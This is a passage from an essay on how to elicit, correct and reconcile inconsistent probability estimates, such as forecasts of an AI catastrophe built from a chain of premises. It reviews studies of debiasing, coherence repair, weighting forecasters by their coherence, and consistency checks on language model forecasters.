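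Balanced unpacking goes further by describing both sides in equal detail, to counter the effects of memory and salience. In the earlier example from support theory, unpacking both sides changed the probability little. Fox and Birke's study of attorneys offers some indirect support. When a description spelled out one side's paths to victory, the attorneys' settlement decisions shifted toward that side.

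A survey about AI could list three routes to catastrophe and three ways of avoiding one. The lists might still be unbalanced, because a far-fetched way of avoiding catastrophe may make survival seem less likely. To guard against this, the designers could have a pessimist write the first list and an optimist write the second, and give some respondents a version with neither list.

### Filling in "anything else"

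People tend to put too little probability on the catch-all, so it needs separate attention. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that both experts and lay people produce only a small share of the possible hypotheses, mostly the ones they already consider likely, and are too confident that their list is complete. They suggest prompting for missing events, asking for extreme or unusual scenarios, and using groups. People who first write down ideas alone produce more varied and better ones than people who brainstorm together. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the research on how people generate such lists rather limited, and better lists do not automatically lead to better probabilities.

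When asking about AI risk, an analyst could ask respondents what "any other cause" might include before asking for its probability. The analyst could also mention in the question a few plausible causes that people often overlook, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident.

These additions should stay inside a single option. With three named causes and a catch-all, an even split gives the catch-all 25%. If the analyst divides the catch-all into three options, each with its own estimate, an even split gives the same causes 50%. Dividing it could therefore overcorrect for neglect of those causes.

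### Explaining a different outcome

Respondents can also do the unpacking themselves. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more likely. In all three experiments, explaining a second outcome reduced this bias. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, but people had to find it plausible.

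Asking people for many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, a study of hindsight bias, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few real alternatives. Asking for two alternatives is therefore safer than asking for ten.

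With this method, respondents write their own examples, so they can't mistake them for a hint as they might with a researcher's list. However, they may give too much weight to scenarios once they have thought them through, as Tetlock and Lebow's historians may have done. Hirt and Markman's results are good evidence that a second explanation can offset the bias from the first, but people who had not explained anything beforehand might have less bias to offset.

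### Correcting the answers afterward

An analyst can also keep the same questions and subtract the bias from the answers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a method that uses differences between answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2040. Both questions are yes-or-no, so in the equal-share formula each answer contains the same w/2, where w is the weight on equal shares. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes this term and leaves 20 percentage points. This difference equals (1 − w)p, where p is the probability of arrival between 2036 and 2040 based on the forecaster's evidence.

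Now suppose the forecaster answers 35% when asked directly about an arrival in those five years. This answer does contain w/2, so the gap between 35% and 20% shows how large the pull is:

w/2 = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, so w = 0.30

p = 0.20/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.29

The same correction lowers the 30% for 2035 to 21% and leaves the 50% for 2040 unchanged. The corrected figures are consistent, because 21% and 29% add up to 50%. In an experiment, Clemen and Ulu found that probabilities corrected with their method depended little, if at all, on the list used, though they call this evidence preliminary. The result also concerns only consistency between lists, and the correction won't fix an estimate based on poor evidence.

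The correction fails if the forecaster remembers the first two answers and subtracts 30% from 50% to get 20%. The weight then appears to be zero, so the analyst corrects nothing. A project report on Grantome, a website about research grants, calls this "logical carryover" and distinguishes it from the habit of giving a number close to the previous one. The project was part of the work behind the survey model of Prava and colleagues. Its researchers asked several overlapping questions and estimated how much weight each person put on their own belief, on equal shares and on earlier answers. They found both kinds of bias for most questions and people.

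The same project also corrected experts' tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, and the researchers confirmed on fresh data that the corrected ranges were more accurate. For the bias toward equal shares, they report finding and estimating the bias, which is a weaker test of the correction.

The coin experiment allows a comparison with the truth. Suleymanov uses a different formula, which applies to the odds of a yes-or-no answer:

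corrected odds = (stated odds)^(1/λ)

λ is 1 if there is no pull toward equal shares and 0 if people rely on equal shares alone. He set λ to about 0.70, the value that makes the students' eleven corrected probabilities add up to 100%. Their estimate of 34% for five heads corresponds to odds of 0.52. The correction reduces the odds to 0.40, or a probability of 28%, which is closer to the true 25%. Across all eleven questions, the correction reduces the average gap between the students' mean estimates and the true probabilities from 5.9 percentage points to 1.8. Dividing every answer by 1.65 would also make them total 100%, but would leave an average gap of 3.0 points.

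This is a large improvement, but no single value of λ works for every list. If the students believed the true probabilities, the best value was 0.82 for the list of eleven options, 0.05 for the list of three, and 2.17 for the list of five. A value above 1 means the answers were more extreme than the truth, so a standard correction would have made them worse. At 0.05, the answers contain too little information to correct, because the correction raises them to the 20th power, which turns a gap between 33% and 34% into a ratio of nearly two to one.

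The pull also differs between groups of people. A single value fitted to all the lists was 0.69 for the students and 0.23 for the food-court customers. To correct forecasts about AI, someone would have to estimate the pull from those forecasters' own answers on the list they used, because a figure from experiments with coins or stock indexes could make the forecasts worse.

### Proposals for arguments about AI

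Carlsmith's restatements try to apply several of these ideas to one argument. The shorter chain reduces the number of estimates that can be biased toward one half, and the version that lists ways to avoid catastrophe shows how each premise could be false. He considers them only a first step, and argues against dropping premises altogether, because a single question can hide how many conditions must be met for a conclusion to hold.

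Using fewer premises does not automatically give a better estimate. Carlsmith's own answers gave about 5% for both chains, but the two results might differ more for people with a stronger pull toward one half. With a weight of 0.3 on one half, someone who shared his view of the evidence would get 3.9% from the long chain and 6.9% from the short one. The short chain's result would be further from his 5% because two of its three steps are unlikely and the pull raises their estimates.

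Merging closely linked steps, as Harms suggests for ordinary training and better safety methods, can reduce poor conditioning as well as middling answers. A forecaster who judges the two together can't forget that if one fails, the other is more likely to fail. But merging can also create another compound event. People overestimated the chance that three spinners would all stop on black, so merging two steps that must both happen could replace an estimate that is too low with one that is too high. Merging is most attractive when the steps share one underlying uncertainty, such as whether making AI safe is easy.

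A third proposal is to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened before judging the next one. This targets the failure to revise that Yudkowsky describes. A forecaster could write a few sentences about how the first two premises came true and what that implies about who was right, instead of just reading "given that the first two premises are true". But explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely, and a vivid story about AI systems seeking power might raise the estimate for the next step more than the evidence warrants. Hirt and Markman's remedy could help if the forecaster also explains how the next step might fail.

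No published experiment appears to have tested any of these three proposals on premises about AI. A basic trial would need only a few hundred forecasters, randomly assigned to the long chain, the short chain, or the long chain with a written description of each earlier step.

### Questions for a three-step argument

The questions below apply these ideas to the earlier chain, in which companies build AI systems that could overpower human institutions, some of the systems try to, and people fail to stop them. The order of the questions matters because the forecaster should answer the first one before seeing the steps in the chain. Nobody has tested this sequence of questions as a whole.

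| Question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| 1. How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2070? | The direct estimate, before the steps can influence it |
| 2. Describe two ways it could happen and two ways the world could avoid it. Would you change your first answer? | Whether the first answer overlooked something |
| 3. How likely is it that companies build such systems by 2070? | The first step |
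| 4. Suppose they have. How did it happen, and how likely is it that some of the systems try to take power by 2070? | The second step, and whether the forecaster has revised other beliefs |
| 5. Suppose that has happened too. How could people stop the systems, how could they fail, and how likely is failure by 2070? | The third step, with both outcomes in mind |
| 6. Without calculating, how likely is it that all three steps happen by 2070? | Whether an overall impression exceeds the product |
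| 7. How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2070 in which at least one of the steps does not happen? | The routes that the chain leaves out |
| 8. Out of 1,000 futures, how many drop out at each step, and how many pass all three? | Whether the forecaster accepts the escapes that the earlier answers imply |

Suppose a forecaster answers 20% to the first question, gives the steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and puts 3% on other routes. The steps multiply to 28%, so the later answers imply a total risk of 31%. If the second question had already raised the direct estimate from 20% to 30%, overlooked possibilities would explain most of the gap between 20% and 31%. If the estimate had stayed at 20%, the forecaster should recheck the steps, starting with whether the 0.5 applies to a world in which AI systems are already trying to take power.

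Someone who answers all eight questions will probably try to be consistent, which hides part of the effect. To measure how much judging the steps changes the direct estimate, a survey would have to ask half its respondents for the direct estimate before they judge the steps and the other half afterward.

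## Checking and repairing inconsistent probabilities

Better questions can reduce the conflicts between a forecaster's answers but seldom remove them all, so an analyst still has to decide which answers to change. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) propose treating stated probabilities as noisy measurements of a person's underlying beliefs. They compare the problem to surveying. A surveyor's angles and distances never quite fit together because every measurement contains some error, so the surveyor uses geometry to find a consistent map that stays close to the measurements.

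### Two ways to read conflicting answers

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 0.4 probability of rain on Monday, 0.8 for rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, and 0.2 for rain on both days. The first two answers imply 0.32 for rain on both days, so at least one of the three is wrong. Under what Lindley and his colleagues call the internal approach, an analyst assumes that the forecaster has coherent beliefs that were distorted when put into numbers, and tries to estimate those beliefs. Under the external approach, an investigator starts with their own coherent probabilities and treats the forecaster's answers as evidence about the weather.

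The two approaches can give quite different numbers. In one example, a person gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its opposite. The second answer implies 0.7 for the event, and the internal approach gives 0.65. The external approach gives 0.77, because the investigator in the example thinks this person is much more likely to give such answers when the event will happen. In an extreme case, a forecaster always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one, so anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

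The external approach needs a track record, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. The internal approach needs only a judgment of how large the errors in each answer are, but its simple form assumes that those errors are random. A bias toward one half affects every answer, so reconciling the answers would leave much of the bias in place.

Lindley and his colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own approach, which is that if people can't give coherent probabilities, it seems odd to rely on someone's coherent judgment of how large the errors are. They reply that the analysis has to assume coherence somewhere, and that a person with time, paper and a pencil can often find and fix their own inconsistencies. They accept that an analyst could often ask the person to do that instead, but think a model helps by showing what information the repair requires.

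### The nearest coherent answers

If the errors are independent and about equally large, the internal approach means choosing the coherent answers that minimize the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.10 to catastrophe and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three ways of avoiding it, and exactly one of these four outcomes must happen. The answers add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so this method subtracts 0.025 from each.

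The table shows the result. The last two columns give the total squared error over all four answers if the outcome in that row happens.

| Outcome | Stated | Repaired | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.075 | 1.1900 | 1.1875 |
| First escape | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.3900 | 0.3875 |
| Second escape | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.7900 | 0.7875 |
| Third escape | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.9900 | 0.9875 |

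The repair reduces the error by 0.0025 whatever happens. Any set of four answers is a point in space, and the coherent sets form a flat region whose corners are the four possible outcomes, each with a 1 for what happens and a 0 for everything else. The repair moves the stated answers to the nearest point of that region, and the move is at a right angle to the region. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the stated answers to any corner is therefore the squared distance from the repaired answers to that corner plus the squared length of the move, which is 4 × 0.025², or 0.0025.

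Bruno de Finetti studied the connection between coherence and accuracy for squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a more general result for continuous proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they state what they believe. For any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome, while no different set scores at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scoring rules that are not simply the sum of a separate score for each event.

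The guarantee is attractive because it holds whatever happens, but the gain can be tiny, less than 1% of the total error in the example. The guarantee also covers only the total error. If catastrophe happens, the squared error for that answer alone rises from 0.81 to about 0.86, because the repair lowered the estimate. The repair also leaves consistent but inaccurate estimates unchanged, such as 0.001 for catastrophe and 0.999 for the escapes when the true risk is 30%.

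Equal subtraction also reduces small probabilities by a larger proportion than large ones. It cuts the estimate for catastrophe by a quarter and the estimate for the first escape by only a twentieth. If the answers had been 0.02 for catastrophe and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.28 for the escapes, the nearest coherent set would put catastrophe at zero, which few people who say 2% mean.

Lindley and his colleagues describe two ways to avoid equal changes. One is to measure changes in log-odds, which assumes that people make smaller absolute errors near 0 and 1. In the first example, this lowers the estimate for catastrophe only to about 0.094. The other is to ask how sure the person is of each answer. They tried this with a man whose probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to 0.83. They asked him for a range around each probability and made larger changes where the range was wider. Equal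 changes would have raised each probability by 0.034. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) considers another measure of distance, from information theory.

### When the product and the direct estimate conflict

An analyst multiplies the probabilities in a chain of premises, so an inconsistency can't be corrected by just dividing an excess among them. In an example from Lindley and his colleagues, a person gives a 0.40 probability of developing cancer, a 0.70 probability of dying from it if it develops, and a direct estimate of 0.35 for dying of cancer. The product of the first two answers is 0.28, which is below the direct estimate. If all three answers have independent errors of the same size, the reconciled probability of dying of cancer is 0.31.

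The adjusted estimate is closer to the product than to the direct estimate, even though the method weights all three answers equally, because multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks an error. If the 0.40 is off by 0.10, the product changes by only 0.07.

The same method applies to the three-step AI chain when a forecaster gives the steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, whose product is 0.28, but gives catastrophe a probability of only 0.10. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

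| Assumed error in the direct estimate | Repaired probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Half as large as the error in each step | 0.17 |
| As large as the error in each step | 0.22 |
| Twice as large as the error in each step | 0.26 |
| As large as the error in each step, in log-odds | 0.18 |

With equal errors, the steps fall to about 0.76, 0.66 and 0.44. The estimate for catastrophe more than doubles, although none of these changes looks large.

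There is little evidence about which answer deserves more trust. In Potash's trial with language models, when the two answers were far apart, the combined answer was usually closer to the truth for one model but usually further from it for another. A weight that suits one forecaster may therefore make another's estimate worse.

The direct and indirect estimates are also rarely independent, since the same person gave both. Lindley and his colleagues illustrate this with an example about an energy crisis, in which a direct estimate of 0.70 and an indirect one of 0.65 combine to 0.67. If the errors in all the answers are independent, the combined estimate is three times as precise as the direct one, where precision is the inverse of the variance. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the combined estimate is still 0.67 but only 1.5 times as precise as the direct one. A forecaster whose direct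 and step-by-step estimates agree should therefore not become much more confident, because both may rest on the same mistaken view of AI.

Conditional probabilities also weaken the mathematical guarantee. Predd and his colleagues proved their theorem for the probabilities of events, where any average of coherent sets is coherent, but averaging coherent estimates for a chain can produce incoherent ones. Suppose one forecaster gives both steps of a chain 0.9 and the conclusion 0.81, while another gives both steps 0.1 and the conclusion 0.01. Each is coherent, but their averages are 0.5 for each step and 0.41 for the conclusion, where coherence requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The coherent answers form a curved surface, so the right-angle argument no longer works for every outcome.

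One way to recover the guarantee is to ask for the probability of the first step, then of the first two together, then of all three. These are probabilities of events, linked by simple inequalities: each answer can be no higher than the one before. If the three steps together imply catastrophe, its probability must also be at least as high as theirs. For a forecaster who gives 0.28 to all three steps and 0.10 to catastrophe, the nearest coherent set gives both 0.19. However, people overestimated the chance that several spinners would all stop on black, so asking about several steps together may introduce a different error.

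### Tests on human forecasts

In an early test, *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (Osherson, Lane and colleagues) applied the nearest-set method to students' estimates for simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the method found coherent probabilities close to them. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) extended the method to panels whose members judge different but related events. The extended method pools the members' estimates and finds the nearest coherent set for the whole panel.

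Osherson and Vardi found that repairing each person's answers improved accuracy, and that repairing the panel's answers together improved it further, according to *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006). Finding the nearest consistent set of probabilities for a large panel took hours, so Predd and his colleagues developed a faster approximation that repairs small groups of related answers in turn. They tested it on forecasts from five panels with 160 people in all, including the stock forecasts Osherson and Vardi had used. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of them "and" or "or" statements. The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better.

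| Panel | Original answers | Each person repaired | Simple average of the panel | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

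Repairing each person's answers reduced the score by between 9% and 19%. The theorem already implied a reduction, so these experiments only measured its size. They show that ordinary incoherence can be large enough to be worth repairing. But many of the original answers were poor. On two panels, people would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25.

In four of the five panels, the simple average did better than repairing each person's estimates separately. Repairing the whole panel's estimates together improved on the simple average by 3% to 14%, so most of the benefit of repairing them together probably came from combining people's views.

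Predd and his colleagues also measured the average probability people gave to true events minus the average they gave to false ones. Individual repair raised this difference in all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks. The guarantee does not cover this measure, so the increase is better evidence that the repairs recovered real information. Repairing the panel together raised the difference further only for stocks, and lowered it slightly for the other four.

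None of the questions asked for a conditional probability. The results support repairing the probabilities of "and" and "or" statements about stocks and basketball, but they do not show that reconciling a direct estimate with a product of conditional probabilities makes the estimate more accurate.

### Giving more weight to coherent people

An analyst can also use incoherence to decide whom to trust. The distance between a person's stated answers and the nearest coherent set measures how incoherent they are. It is 0.05 in the example with three escapes. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, gave judges different weights according to their likely credibility, and tried their method on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election. Their formula for turning incoherence into a weight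 can be written as

weight = e^(−β × distance)

The constant β sets how severe the penalty is. If β is 10, a person with a distance of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a distance of 0.20 gets 0.14.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, repaired inconsistent probabilities and weighted them by coherence, which improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that repair always helped, while the benefit of weighting varied. Weighting helped more on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

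*The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reanalyzed the answers of the 58 students in the 2013 experiments to find out why weighting works. The students had judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one set stated that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Some students saw the four statements together, while others saw them separated by questions on all the other topics.

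Collins and colleagues repaired everyone's answers first, so that any further gain came from the weights. At best, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%. It worked better when the related statements were far apart. People who know that Armstrong came first will give consistent answers however far apart the questions are, but people who are guessing will probably forget their earlier numbers. When the statements appear together, people who are guessing can also make their numbers add up.

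This explanation is discouraging for AI risk, because nobody knows the answer the way people know about Armstrong. Weighting by coherence can also favor people who are certain and wrong, or who answer 50% to both a statement and its opposite. Among Tetlock and Lebow's experts on the missile crisis, those with a high need for closure were more coherent, but there was no sign that they were more accurate. On an AI risk panel, these weights might mainly favor people with settled opinions.

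Collins and colleagues tested whether coherence is instead a general skill by weighting people by their consistency on other topics. This weighting helped only a little when the related statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) approach the same idea with a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

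In a second set of experiments, which included conditional probabilities, 2,858 people learned some facts about the genes of two turtle species and estimated others. Weighting by coherence usually reduced the error again, although with the most severe penalty, groups of 100 sometimes did worse than groups of 25. But the facts were enough to calculate every answer exactly, so people who reasoned consistently from them were also correct, whereas people judging premises about AI have no such facts to start from.

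### Consistency checks on language models

Consistency checks are especially useful for language models, because a researcher can ask thousands of related questions in separate conversations and score the answers immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Two of them tested the multiplication rule, one on two-step chains and the other on three-step chains.

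Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving two complementary outcomes probabilities that total 110%. o1-mini failed the two-step check in 41% of cases for questions from forecasting websites and in 66% of cases for questions written from news articles. For the three-step check, the figures were 30% and 54%.

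Because the questions had already resolved, the researchers could test whether more consistent models were also more accurate. The table gives correlations between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to make larger errors.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step chain | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step chain | 0.78 | 0.75 |
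| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" statements | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two chain checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while some other checks hardly predicted it. One reason may be that a model can pass the easier checks with uninformative answers. If it answers 50% to everything, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but it fails the chain checks because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

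The correlations compare a fairly small selection of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But general ability does not seem to explain the whole result, because errors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the same two sets of questions.

All these models are now old. Newer ones have improved unevenly. GPT-5 and several models in *OptimismBench* were almost perfect on some coherence tests and much worse on others, so a good result on one check is weak evidence about the others. We need a new test to see whether chain checks still predict accuracy among current models.

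Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o mini the original question and related ones, adjusted the answers to be consistent with each other, and kept the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

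This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for all the related answers, whereas the system kept only one of them. A poor answer to a related question can make a good answer to the original question less accurate after repair. Anyone who repairs all the answers in a survey but cares only about the probability of catastrophe faces the same problem.

Researchers can't yet compare consistency with accuracy for events as distant as an AI catastrophe. Paleka and colleagues therefore created 3,000 further checks from questions that will resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers can then test whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years.
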